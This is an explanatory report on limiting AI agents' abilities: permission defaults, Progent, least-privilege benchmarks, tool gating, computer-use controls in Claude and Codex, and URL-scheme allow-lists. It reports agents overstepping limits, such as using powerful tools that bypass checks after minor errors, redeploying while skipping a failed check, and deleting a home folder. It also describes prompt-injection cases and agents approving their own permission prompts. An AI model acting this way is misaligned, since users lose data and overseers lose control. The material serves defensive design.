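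The third premise is true of an ability that is off if the software enforces the setting and the agent has no other way to do the same thing. Turning off a file-deletion tool achieves little if the agent can still delete files through the shell. The premise is false of an ability that is on but unused, such as the PocketOS token's power to delete storage volumes.

Leaving an ability off also has drawbacks that are missing from the argument. A user whose agent can't run commands may instead copy them from a chatbot into a terminal, where no software checks them. The default also inconveniences some people more than others. Someone with limited use of their hands may need screen control every day, and on a shared office computer they would first have to persuade an administrator to turn it on.

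The argument for keeping an ability off by default is therefore strong for screen control on a general-purpose computer and weak for the shell in a coding agent. In both cases, the default doesn't help people who turn the ability on, even though their agents are the ones that can do the damage.

### What happened when Microsoft blocked Office macros

Ordinary software provides a large test of such a change. For years, criminals emailed Office files containing harmful *macros*, which are small programs inside documents. Office already kept these macros off when a person opened the file, but showed a yellow bar with a button to enable them. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office on Windows would block macros in files from the internet. A red warning bar without the button replaced the yellow one, and users then had to take several steps outside the document to enable a macro.

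Proofpoint, an email-security company, found that the use of macros in the attack campaigns it tracked fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022 (*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, 2022). Over the same period, the number of campaigns that used other kinds of attachment, mainly disc images, compressed archives and Windows shortcut files, rose by nearly 175%.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the new default. Microsoft began rolling out the block in April 2022, withdrew it in early July after complaints and resumed it later that month, so much of the drop came before the block had reached most users. Microsoft was also restricting an older type of Excel macro during these months, and attackers probably reacted to the announcements as well as to the software. Proofpoint also counted campaigns rather than infected computers, so its figures don't measure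 how much harm the change prevented.

The case is still useful for designing a switch because Microsoft kept macros off by default and made them harder to turn on. When the button to enable them sat directly above the document, a message like "click Enable to read this invoice" was often enough to get people to click it. An agent's risky abilities would have a similar weakness if the product offered to turn them on in the middle of a task, when the user wants it finished.

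The attackers' move to other attachments is less of a warning about model error, because an agent that misreads a request hasn't spent months studying the restriction and planning around it, as criminals do. Agents do try substitutes when something fails, though. One of Anthropic's agents, for example, repeated a deployment with an option that skipped the failed check. A vendor that turns off one ability should therefore look at what the agent can still do with the others.

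### Granting abilities one task at a time

Many security researchers consider a standing switch too coarse, even if the vendor chooses its default well. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of software frameworks for building agents. By default, these frameworks controlled which abilities an agent had but did not check whether it was authorised to make a particular call. A switch for email, for example, would determine whether the agent can send messages, but not to whom or about what.

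Alternatively, an agent can start each task with very few permissions and receive more as it needs them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends this approach.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The list calls for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. A language model then proposes new rules that also allow reading emails and posting to Slack. Before they take effect, a *solver*, a program that works out the consequences of logical rules, compares them with the old ones. New rules need approval if they would allow anything extra, but apply at once if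 they only remove permissions. For example, when the agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, the rules narrow to allow only messages addressed to `alice`.

One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The instruction may mislead both the agent and the model that writes the rules. But sending email would require a new permission, which can't take effect without approval, so Progent blocks the call.

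On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions, Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Christodorescu and colleagues cite slightly different figures. Only 6% of the rule changes in the AgentDojo tests needed approval, so a person reviewing them would get far fewer requests than one approving every action. Progent's protection against model error is less certain, because a model writes the first set of rules from the user's request. If it misinterprets the request, the rules may permit the mistake.

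Progent limits what an agent may do at each step, and Parkinson and colleagues propose also limiting how long it may do it. Under their *elastic least privilege*, the agent always holds a small baseline of permissions and can temporarily gain others, up to a limit that the owner sets. Each temporary permission expires and uses up part of a budget that refills over time. More powerful permissions use more of the budget. As an illustration, Parkinson and colleagues give reading a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9.

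The price also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something, all in the same session. If the agent has already held a fraction φ of the combination, the price is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), which is 1.5 with one of the three and 3 with two. The system refuses the third at any price. Permissions the agent has given back still count, because it may remember what it read.

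The agent can see the prices and return permissions it no longer needs. Parkinson and colleagues have not built or tested the system, and they say it is an open question whether agents would use the prices sensibly.

### Do agents choose the least powerful tool?

If agents always chose the weakest tool that could do the job, giving them broad permissions would matter less. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do in 544 simulated scenarios. In each, the agent gets a task and six tools, three ordinary and three more powerful. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the company's HR system, which checks the change and notifies the people concerned, or write directly to the employee database and bypass the checks.

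Any of the six tools can complete the task, so an agent never has to use a powerful one. Two language models checked this for each scenario, and human reviewers then discarded cases where an ordinary tool was inadequate.

The ordinary tools do produce temporary errors, such as a lost connection. After an error, the agent can retry, switch to another tool or stop, and it has five turns in all. Yang and colleagues called a run over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Of the eleven agents, each built on a different model, six did this in more than 30% of scenarios.

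Agents chose powerful tools much more often after ordinary tools failed. With GPT-5.2, the agent chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios. In 13 more, it chose one after one ordinary tool had failed, and in another 35, after two had failed.

General safety training did not reliably help. AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests, cut one model's harm score from 41.9% to 6.7% on a standard test, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training agents to prefer ordinary tools worked better. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, and its rate was 27.0%, compared with 64.9% in the main test.

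*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran the scenarios on eight models and tested two simple remedies. One was a label on every tool giving its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. The other was an instruction to use minimum permissions and, after a failure, to retry at the same level first. The table shows the share of over-privileged runs for the seven models that both teams tested.

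| Model | Yang and colleagues | Rerun, no remedy | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
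| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The two sets of results are broadly similar except for Llama-3.1-8B. In the rerun, this model often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist, which ended the run, so part of its low rate is due to unfinished runs. That may not explain the whole gap, since the two teams also ordered the tools differently and ran the models differently.

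These rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, where tools don't always fail on the first call. When Parkinson and colleagues removed the errors, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios. But the measure is too lenient in one way, because it leaves out runs in which an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though a second call to any ordinary tool would have succeeded. Including those runs raises the rate for Kimi K2.5 from 18.0% to 87.3%.

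The same leniency makes the labels look more effective than they are. On most models, labels alone mainly made the agent try more ordinary tools before it used a powerful one anyway. Combining the labels with the instruction did more. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of the scenarios without any powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom overstepped, but it often stopped and reported the errors, which inconveniences the user but doesn't cause an accident. As a result, without a remedy it completed only 19.9% of scenarios.

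Real choices can also be less clear than those in the benchmark. As *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out, Yang and colleagues' reviewers discarded scenarios where it was unclear which tool was more powerful. If one tool can read every email and another can change a single calendar, neither is obviously less powerful, so a rule to choose the least powerful tool doesn't determine which one to use.

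Even with the best combination of labels and instructions, some models used powerful tools in more than half of the scenarios, counting late uses. Removing the tools would have prevented all of these uses. In the HR example, an agent without database access would have had to retry the HR system or give up.

### A system that narrows the tools at each step

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) proposes *Risk-Aware Causal Gating*, a system that selects which tools to show the model before each step. A developer first describes every tool by what it needs, what it produces and how risky it is. The system uses these descriptions to find a route from the current situation to the user's goal, and it shows the model only the tools for the next step. It hides a risky tool until the required authorisation is in place, such as a confirmed recipient for an email.

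Suppose the user wants to reply to Dana's email about the budget. The agent has to search for the email, read it, draft a reply and send it. The sending tool appears only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If the user asks for a summary of the same email, the tools for sending and deleting never appear. When no trusted step can supply a missing authorisation, the software keeps the tool hidden and asks the user to intervene.

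The software chooses the route with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A tool that only reads adds 0 to the total risk, a reversible change adds 1, and an irreversible or externally visible action adds 4. The operator sets λ, which determines how many extra steps the software will take to avoid a risk. For example, a two-step shortcut with one irreversible step scores 2 + 4λ and a safe five-step route scores 5, so the software chooses the safe route if λ is above 0.75.

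Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the system on 182 simulated tasks with a library of about 100 tools. The agent could see 26 risky tools at each step when every tool was visible, and an average of 0.18 when λ was set to 2. They also scripted an agent to follow any planted instruction it had the tools to carry out. It followed every one when all tools were visible and none under the system. In tests with seven real models, a simpler filter that ignored risk let through 25% of the planted calls, while the full system let through none.

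The wrongful refusal rate was the share of tasks that needed a risky tool and failed because the software never showed it. This rate was zero with λ at 2 and 50% with λ at 0.5. A lower λ leads to more refusals, even though it gives risk less weight, because the software chooses the risky shortcut without having the authorisation for it. The software then hides the tool, and the task cannot continue. With a higher λ, it takes the longer route, picks up the authorisation on the way and finishes the task.

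The result of zero is close to a best case, because the tools and their results were simulated and the software had a correct description of what each tool did. In a real product, a wrong description could cause the software to hide a tool the user needs or reveal a dangerous one. The approach also works only with tools whose effects a developer can list in advance, which excludes a general shell.

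Some of the authorisations would do little to stop a model's mistakes. In the benchmark, reading a file is enough to authorise its deletion. In Qu and colleagues' test, the file `.env.old` held the only copy of the passwords. Under this rule, an agent that had opened the file and wrongly decided it was rubbish could still have deleted it. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that the system does not catch a wrong target once the tool is authorised.

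Other ways of confining an agent have blocked more legitimate work. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested IsolateGPT, which puts each tool in a separate compartment with its own language model. On tasks that needed several tools, IsolateGPT raised false alarms in up to 20% of cases and lowered task success by up to 34%. The paper also presents SEAgent, which labels every agent and tool and applies fixed rules to the flow of information between them. Ji, Wu and colleagues report that SEAgent raised very few false alarms in most scenarios and had about the same task success as an agent with no protection.

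Ji and colleagues compared their own system with a rival, so they have an interest in the result, and an independent test would be stronger evidence. They also assume that agents exceed their privileges only when an attacker prompts them to. Yang and colleagues saw agents do so after no more than a lost connection, and SEAgent's results don't show how many of those errors it would stop.

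## Gating control of the keyboard and mouse

Hiding tools until a task needs them works only if someone can describe in advance what each tool does. That isn't possible for control of the keyboard and mouse, which vendors call *computer use*, because its effect depends on what is on the screen. This also makes it useful, because an agent can work in programs that other software can't connect to, such as an old accounting program or a hardware control panel. Vendors therefore have to decide how much of the screen an agent may operate once someone has switched the ability on.

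### From screenshot to click

Computer use follows the same cycle as other tool calls, except that the model gets a picture back. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes a version in which the model outputs a list of actions, such as clicking at certain coordinates or pressing a key. The software performs them in order, then sends the model a new screenshot.

To click, the software has the operating system inject a mouse event at the chosen point. The program under the pointer normally responds as if a person had clicked.

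The model often chooses that point on a scaled-down screenshot. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, a guide to the command-line version of Claude Code, uses the example of a 16-inch MacBook Pro, whose screenshots shrink from 3456×2234 pixels to about 1372×887. If the model chooses the point (410, 220) on the smaller image, the click has to land at about (1033, 554) on the full-size one, and a one-pixel error grows to about two and a half pixels. Anthropic advises users to enlarge text and controls that are too small for Claude to read.

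A screenshot can also be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. For example, a calendar reminder might pop up and receive a click meant for the window behind it. When the model returns several actions at once, it chooses the later ones without seeing what the first one did. OpenAI's *Computer Use* guide tells Codex users to cancel the task if the agent starts working in the wrong window.

### What the gate can see

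Suppose a user asks an agent to remove a duplicate customer from an accounting program. With a dedicated tool, the model might output `delete_account(id=4471)`. The software can refuse every call with that name, require a person's approval, or check whether account 4471 has unpaid invoices. With the mouse, the same deletion reaches the software as `click(410, 220)`. The same call might have pressed Cancel if the window had been slightly further to the left. Key presses are as ambiguous, since Enter can start a new line, send a message or confirm a deletion.

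A user's bug report on OpenAI's forum, *Computer Use on Windows fails during app/window discovery with 0x80070003*, lists functions in Codex's Windows interface, including `list_windows`, `click` and `launch_app`. A vendor could put an approval prompt on `launch_app`, but a prompt on every `click` would interrupt the user constantly without showing what the click would do. This is why Christodorescu and colleagues rejected policies at the level of clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic warns users of Cowork, its agent for office tasks, that computer use works "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools".

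A gate can partly work out what a click will do by examining the screen as well as the call. Many programs give their buttons names that screen readers can speak aloud to blind users, and the gate could look up the name of the button at the chosen point. But some buttons have no name, and others are called only "OK". A second model could read the screenshot instead, though it might make the same mistakes as the agent.

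Anthropic has gone furthest in web browsers, where its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* sets rules by what an action means. The agent needs explicit approval to enter sensitive information or grant an authorisation, and it may not make purchases or permanently delete anything, whatever the user has allowed. *Desktop application*, Anthropic's guide to the desktop version of Claude Code, describes classifiers that review clicks and typing on outside websites in every permission mode. Such rules work only if the model applying them recognises what an action will do, for example that clicking a button marked "Continue" completes a purchase.

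### The operating system's own gates

On a Mac, an agent needs two permissions from the user. *Accessibility* lets a program click, type and scroll in other programs, and *Screen Recording* lets it see them. With only Screen Recording, the agent could see other programs but not operate them with the mouse and keyboard.

These permissions are broad. Accessibility applies equally to a calculator and a banking app, and to harmless and dangerous clicks. OpenAI's guide therefore separates the macOS permissions, which let Codex operate apps at all, from Codex's own approvals, which determine the apps it may use. macOS enforces its permissions, but the user relies on OpenAI's software to enforce the approvals.

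The permissions also apply to a program rather than a task. A person who runs Claude Code from the command line grants them to the terminal app, and other programs started from the same terminal can generally use them too. The permissions remain in place after the task ends.

Windows has no equivalent pair of prompts for ordinary desktop programs, and Claude's computer use is ready as soon as the user turns on the setting, according to Anthropic's desktop guide. Windows does restrict simulated input according to each running program's *integrity level*, which is normally medium for programs a user starts and high for programs started with administrator rights. A program can send simulated input only to programs at its own level or below, unless it is specially approved assistive software. An agent at the medium level can therefore press buttons in Excel but not in a terminal that the user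 started as an administrator. Windows doesn't report to the sender that this rule blocked the input, so the agent's only sign may be that the next screenshot looks the same.

The rule protects the system much better than it protects the user's work, because email, spreadsheet and accounting programs normally run at the medium level, where the agent can reach them. A user can also raise the agent's level. OpenAI says that if someone starts the Codex app as an administrator, the agent inherits those rights. The Windows restriction would then no longer separate the agent from other programs at the high level.

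### Claude's three levels of access

Claude's computer use is off by default. In the desktop app, the user turns it on in the settings. On the command line, they enable it for each project, and it stays on for that project. If a user asks for a task that needs computer use while it is off, Claude tells them it could do the task if they enabled it. Like the yellow macro bar in Office, this offer appears when the user is tempted to accept it, but unlike in Office, they have to leave the conversation and find the setting.

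Even with the ability turned on, Claude needs the user's permission for each app. The first time Claude needs to use an app, the user can allow it for the current session or refuse. If the session came from Dispatch, a feature for sending Claude tasks from a phone, the approval expires after 30 minutes.

Claude's level of access to an approved app depends on the app's category, and users can't change it. Claude can view browsers and trading platforms but not click or type in them. In terminals and code editors, it can click and scroll but can't type or use keyboard shortcuts. It has full control of all other approved apps, although some powerful ones, such as the system settings, carry an extra warning.

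Anthropic says it set the levels to steer Claude towards more precise tools. Computer use is the broadest and slowest way to do a task, so Claude is supposed to try connecting directly to the service, using the shell or using its browser extension first. Since Claude can't type into a terminal window, it has to run commands through its shell tool, where the software can read each command and apply the user's rules.

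This reason doesn't explain the restriction on trading platforms, for which a more precise tool may not exist. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* does say that the company trains Claude to avoid stock trading. It also says that investment and cryptocurrency apps are blocked by default, whereas the desktop guide lists trading platforms as view-only. Claude can't click Buy under either description, but under the second it can read the user's holdings once they approve the app.

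The restrictions also vary by version. Computer use works on macOS and Windows in the desktop app, but only on macOS from the command line. Desktop users can list apps that Claude may never use, an option the command-line version doesn't yet offer. In Cowork on macOS 15 or later, Claude works in background windows without moving the user's pointer. The command-line version hides other apps while it works, and the user can press Esc to stop it. Only one Claude Code session can control the computer at a time, which prevents conflicting changes to the screen.

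### Codex's exclusions

Codex gained computer use on macOS in April 2026 and on Windows at the end of May, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows*. The user installs a plugin, grants two system permissions if on a Mac, and approves each app when Codex first needs it. Choosing "Always allow" lets Codex use that app in later tasks without asking.

According to OpenAI's guide from mid-2026, Codex cannot operate terminal apps or its own window, authenticate as an administrator, or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts. The guide does not describe levels of access.

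OpenAI says automating terminals or Codex itself could bypass Codex's security policies. When Codex runs a command through its shell tool, the user's sandbox and approval settings apply. If it typed the same command into a terminal window, the command would run as though the user had typed it. An agent that could click in Codex's own window might approve its own requests.

The guide gives no separate reason for the other two exclusions, but a similar argument applies. A permission prompt is meant to get a decision from a person, and it fails to do that if the agent presses Allow.

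*Codex Computer Use on Windows* (2026), a blog article, describes the same exclusions for Windows, including its prompts for administrator approval. On a Mac, Codex has its own cursor, and several agents can work in parallel without disturbing the user's other apps, as Help Net Security's *Codex can now operate between apps. Where are the boundaries?* (2026) reported at the launch. But on Windows it takes over the active desktop, according to jxnl.co's *Three ways Codex can use a computer* (2026). The Windows article suggests running Codex in a virtual machine, following its progress from a phone, or letting it work unattended. Working unattended prevents the user from interfering with Codex but leaves nobody to notice a wrong click.

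On a Mac, users could also enable *locked use*, which let Codex keep working after the computer had locked. Codex temporarily unlocked the Mac, covered every display and locked it again if it detected local keyboard or pointer input. These measures protect against a passer-by but not against a mistaken click by Codex, which the covered displays would hide. OpenAI advises users to stay present for tasks that involve payments, passwords or account settings.

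By July 2026, OpenAI had merged the Codex app into its ChatGPT desktop app. In a hands-on test, TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* found a setting that let ChatGPT control any app on the computer. With the general permissions at their default, ChatGPT still asked before it opened apps or changed files. Changing the general permissions to full access let it edit files and run commands without approval. TechFinitive considered combining full access with "any app" the riskiest choice. It also reported that OpenAI had admitted that Codex, when given full access on Macs, had deleted the home folder while trying to define a temporary directory.

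| Question | Claude | Codex, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What turns the ability on? | A setting in the desktop app, or one per project on the command line | Installing a plugin |
| How long does approval of an app last? | One session, or 30 minutes through Dispatch | Indefinitely, if the user chooses "Always allow" |
| What can the agent do in a browser? | Look | Look, click and type |
| What can it do in a terminal window? | Look, click and scroll | Nothing |
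| Can it approve system permission prompts? | No stated exclusion | No |

### What each design loses

Claude's levels prevent some legitimate work. Claude can't use screen control to fill in a web form, so the user has to set up one of Anthropic's browser tools. It also can't test how a code editor responds to typing. Codex can type in an editor or a browser, but it can't test a terminal app by operating its window. If an installation needs an administrator's password, a person has to come back and enter it.

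The levels also provide less protection than they seem to. An agent that can only click in a code editor may still press a button that discards the day's changes. An accountant might want Claude to read a bookkeeping program without changing anything, but the program falls under "everything else", so the choice is between full control and none. A little-known program that Anthropic has not classified would presumably get full control too. This is the opposite of a fail-safe default, although the user still has to approve the app first.

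Codex has a similar problem with browsers. A user may approve Chrome so that Codex can check a sales dashboard, but the approval covers the whole browser, not just that site. OpenAI warns that Codex can use pages where the user is already signed in, and that websites may treat its clicks as the user's own. If the user chooses "Always allow", Codex keeps this access for later, unrelated tasks.

Claude is stricter than Codex with browsers but less strict with terminals. Anthropic and OpenAI both want commands to go through the shell tool, where they can check them. Anthropic applies the same principle to the web, while OpenAI's guide recommends dedicated connections where they exist but still lets the agent use the browser.

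Gates on individual apps also can't confine an action's effects to the app the user approved. In Anthropic's example, a link in an email program may open in Chrome even if the user never gave Claude access to Chrome. The software can keep the Chrome window out of Claude's screenshots but can't stop the link from opening. The guide to the desktop app likewise warns that Claude may affect a denied app by acting in another app. Claude's computer use runs on the user's actual desktop, with no sandbox to contain such effects.

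### How often clicks go wrong

The companies' user guides don't give a rate of wrong clicks. Anthropic writes that reading Slack messages through the screen is much slower and "more error-prone" than through a direct connection, and that complex tasks sometimes need a second try. TechFinitive's reviewer watched ChatGPT find a playlist in Spotify and produce a credible magazine cover in Adobe InDesign, but these few successes don't show how often it fails. Just creating a blank page took it two and a half minutes.

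Task scores wouldn't provide that rate either. An agent that clicks the wrong menu, notices and still finishes would pass a test of the final result. Such a test may also miss damage along the way, such as a changed setting or the lost password file in Qu and colleagues' comparison. To measure the risk of screen control, researchers would have to record each wrong action, whether the agent corrected it, and what damage remained.

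Even a low error rate can matter because screen tasks take many steps. If the chance of an error is *p* at each of *n* independent steps, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^50, or just over 39%. If a direct connection to the app did the same job in one call with the same 1% chance of error, the total would stay at 1%. Preferring precise tools therefore leaves fewer chances for error, and it also lets the software check what each call means.

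However, the steps are unlikely to be independent. An agent that misreads an icon once will probably misread it again, and if it has the wrong window in front, all its next clicks may be wrong. When errors cluster like this, fewer tasks are affected for the same average error rate. At the extreme, an agent could fail at every step in one task out of a hundred and make no errors in the other ninety-nine. It would still average a 1% error rate per step, but only 1% of its tasks would contain an error. But if 1% is the chance of a *first* error at each step, the 39% figure remains correct however many errors follow.

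Most errors do no harm. A click on an empty part of a window usually does nothing, and an agent that opens the wrong menu can close it after seeing the next screenshot. Suppose, for illustration, that one error in a hundred causes lasting damage. With the same 1% error rate and 50 independent steps, the chance of damage is about 0.5% per task. A person who gives the agent ten such tasks every working day should then expect damage about once every 20 working days.

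The agent has no reason to correct a mistake that looks normal in the next screenshot. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) describes staff who copy information from a patient's medical record into an insurer's website to request approval for an MRI scan. If an agent doing this job copied the date of an earlier injury, every click could still land in the right place and the form would look complete. A gate that works by app would not stop the error, because the user would have approved both apps.

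## Allow-lists of URL schemes

An agent can start another program without using the mouse, by opening a link. The *URL scheme*, the part of the address before the first colon, determines which program the computer starts. Most links an agent handles begin with `https` and lead to a web page, but others can start a phone call, a saved automation or a code editor. Vendors can limit this with a short allow-list of schemes.

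### What the computer does with a link

Suppose a program passes the URL `mailto:dana@example.com?subject=Budget` to the operating system to open. The system reads the scheme, `mailto`, and looks up the program registered for it, called the *handler*. In this case, the handler is the user's mail program. The system starts it with the URL as input, and the mail program interprets the rest and opens a draft to Dana with the subject filled in.

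The list of registered handlers grows as the user installs software. Microsoft Office, for example, adds a scheme called `ms-word`. *Restrictions on File Urls*, a page on browser engineer Eric Lawrence's blog text/plain, shows an `ms-word` link that makes Word download a document from a website. On a computer without Word, the same link produces an error or does nothing. Code that opens links can start any registered program and give it the link as input, and the developer can't know which programs are registered on a particular user's machine.

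Links with the `file` scheme can do even more, because what happens also depends on the type of file. A link to a spreadsheet normally opens it in a spreadsheet program, while a link to a program may run it. ToDesktop's *Open External JS Check*, a page for desktop app developers, gives a harmless example in which one line of code starts the calculator on a Mac by opening `file:///Applications/Calculator.app`.

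If a general ability is rated by its worst use, as a shell is, then the ability to open any link is as risky as the most powerful link handler on the machine. A list that permits only web and email links limits the worst outcome to whatever the browser or mail program can do with an address.

### The check, step by step

Cockayne (2026), in *URL Scheme Validation Specification*, sets out a check for a toolkit written in the programming language Go. A security audit had found a function in the toolkit that passed any address to the operating system. The only code that used the function gave it a well-formed email link, so the flaw had no effect yet, but another developer could have reused the function for addresses from elsewhere. The new check works in this order:

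1. Refuse the address if it is empty or longer than 8,192 bytes.
2. Refuse it if it contains control characters, such as line breaks, which a handler might misread.
3. Parse it with Go's standard parser, and refuse it if the parser reports an error.
4. Compare the scheme with `https`, `http` and `mailto`, ignoring capital letters.
5. Refuse every other scheme, and pass the address on only if it matches.

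The parser matters because a simple text search ignores an address's structure. For example, a test for whether an address begins with `https://example.com` would accept `https://example.com.attacker.net`, which belongs to a different site, and reject `HTTPS://example.com`, which is the right site with its scheme in capitals. A parser separates the scheme from the hostname, so the software can compare each one exactly.

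In Cockayne's tests, the check has to accept `Https://example.com` and refuse `example.com`, which has no scheme. A person would probably understand the second address, but the software would have to guess which scheme to add.

Even an approved address can be dangerous if the software opens it through a shell. A shell gives some characters a special meaning, so it may treat part of the address as another command. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a guide for developers who use that standard to connect agents to tools, forbids opening addresses this way and recommends using the operating system's own function for opening links.

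The check covers only the address it receives, and a website can answer with a *redirect*, an instruction to load a different address. Software that fetches pages itself can check each new address before loading it. The Model Context Protocol guide recommends this for addresses that a program fetches while setting up a login. Software that hands the link to a browser can't check the new addresses, because the browser follows the redirects. The user depends on the browser's rules. Chrome and Edge, for example, don't let an ordinary web page send the user to a `file` address, and browsers usually ask before they start another program.

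### Why a deny-list fails here

A deny-list, which permits every scheme except a few dangerous ones, can miss harmful schemes because any app can register a new one when the user installs it. For example, a list written in January would not include a scheme that a new automation app registers in March. No vendor knows what every app on every customer's computer does with a link.

Cockayne chose an allow-list for this reason. The Model Context Protocol guide recommends one too, but it also lists schemes that developers must reject, including `javascript`, `data`, `file`, `vbscript` and "other potentially dangerous schemes", a phrase nobody could turn into a complete list. For login pages, the guide permits only `https`, plus `http` for a server on the developer's own machine, so a correct implementation would already reject the named schemes.

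An allow-list will block some useful links. For example, if a user asks an agent to join a video meeting and the link uses the meeting app's own scheme, Cockayne's check would block it. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this kind of mistake, because the user notices at once that the meeting did not open.

Cockayne also hard-coded the list, so adding a scheme requires a code change and a security review. This suits a toolkit that opens only web pages and emails, but it would frustrate users of an assistant meant to work with all their apps. Such an assistant could ask about an unlisted scheme and name the program that would start, since most people know whether they want to open their meeting app but not what `zoommtg` means.

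### Ten links compared

The verdicts below are for a general-purpose assistant that opens links on a person's computer. They assume that the model makes a mistake and that no attacker is involved.

| Link | What handles it? | Possible harm from a mistaken call | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `https://example.com/pricing` | The browser | The user sees the wrong page | Allow |
| `https://example.com/cancel?order=4471` | The browser | The site may cancel an order as soon as the page loads | The scheme passes, but ask first |
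| `mailto:dana@example.com?cc=team@example.com&subject=Budget` | The mail program | The user sends a draft without noticing a wrong recipient | Allow, but leave sending to the user |
| `tel:+15550100` | A calling app | The app offers to call, or calls, the wrong number | Ask first |
| `file:///Applications/Calculator.app` | The operating system, according to the file type | A program starts, or a private document opens on a shared screen | Refuse |
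| `javascript:alert(1)` | The browser or app that receives the link | Code runs inside whatever page is open | Refuse |
| `data:text/html,<h1>hi</h1>` | The browser or app that receives the link | A page appears that no website published | Refuse |
| `ms-settings:display` | Windows Settings | The user changes a setting on the wrong page | Refuse by default |
| `shortcuts://run-shortcut?name=Tidy` | Apple's Shortcuts app | A saved automation moves or deletes files | Refuse |
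| `vscode://file/Users/ana/notes.txt` | Visual Studio Code | The user edits the wrong file | Refuse, except perhaps in a coding product |

The two `https` links show how little the scheme reveals about what a link does. Under web standards, loading a page should not cancel an order or delete anything, but some sites ignore this. An agent that opens a "cancel" link to see what it does may therefore cancel the order. The path and the words after the question mark give some warning, though a site can use any words there.

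Email links are fairly safe because they normally produce a draft, which the user can read before sending. They can still go wrong without an attacker. Characters such as `&` separate the fields of a `mailto` address, so if a program inserts the subject "Q&A notes" without encoding it, the mail program may read the subject as just "Q". The same mistake with different text could add a recipient. Cockayne therefore requires developers to encode every field before they call the function, because the fields they intended cannot be determined from the finished address that reaches the check.

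Software that receives a `javascript` or `data` link usually interprets the contents itself, as code or as a page, instead of starting a separate program as it does for the other schemes in the table. In a browser this may affect only one tab, but many desktop apps display their own windows as web pages. Code that runs in such a window may be able to use whatever the app can use, which for an agent might include its tools.

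A `file` link can do harm even when it doesn't start a program. According to text/plain, when a `file` address points to another computer, Windows may try to sign in to that computer automatically. This can send it the user's account name and a scrambled form of their password.

Settings links are the clearest example of harmless links that the list blocks. `ms-settings:display` only opens a page, and allowing it would make an assistant that helps people adjust their screen more useful. A vendor could add the scheme after reviewing everything the handler accepts. No vendor can do such a review for `shortcuts`, because the effect depends on which automations the user has saved, and a shortcut named "Tidy" might sort screenshots for one person and empty a folder for another.

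### Claude's rules for connectors

Anthropic combines a list of schemes with a list of sites. A *connector* links Claude to an outside service, and some connectors display an interactive app inside the chat. The app runs in a sandboxed frame and must send Claude a `ui/open-link` request to open an external page. The Model Context Protocol's *Interface McpUiOpenLinkResult* allows the receiving program to reply with a refusal, for example because of its security policy.

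When an embedded app tries to open a web page, Claude normally shows the user a window with the full destination and opens the page only if the user confirms. Anthropic's *Opening external links from MCP Apps* explains that this prevents the app from silently redirecting the user. Connectors published in Anthropic's directory, but not those that users add themselves, can list destinations that open without the window.

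An entry on the list can be a secure web address, such as `https://docs.example.com`, or a custom scheme, such as `example-app`. A web entry covers every page on exactly that hostname. If a connector lists `https://example.com`, then `https://example.com/pricing` opens without confirmation, but `https://blog.example.com` and the unencrypted `http://example.com` still need it. Claude ignores entries that fit neither form.

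A custom scheme has to belong to the connector's own app. Anthropic rejects general and reserved schemes, including `file`, `javascript`, `data`, `mailto`, `tel` and several that open parts of Windows. A project-management service could list a scheme that opens a project in its own desktop app, but not one that starts a phone call or opens a local file.

The rejected schemes form a deny-list inside the allow-list. Like any deny-list, it could on its own miss something, such as another company's automation scheme. The ownership requirement is meant to close that gap, but two apps can register the same scheme name. The requirement's protection therefore depends on how carefully Anthropic examines each entry and on which app is set as the handler on the user's computer.

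A listed destination opens without confirmation only after a real user gesture, such as clicking a button in the app. If the app sends the request on a timer, or too long after the click, the confirmation window appears. This stops an app from opening pages while the user is reading something else. The gesture doesn't show that the user wanted that particular page, since the button might say only "Continue".

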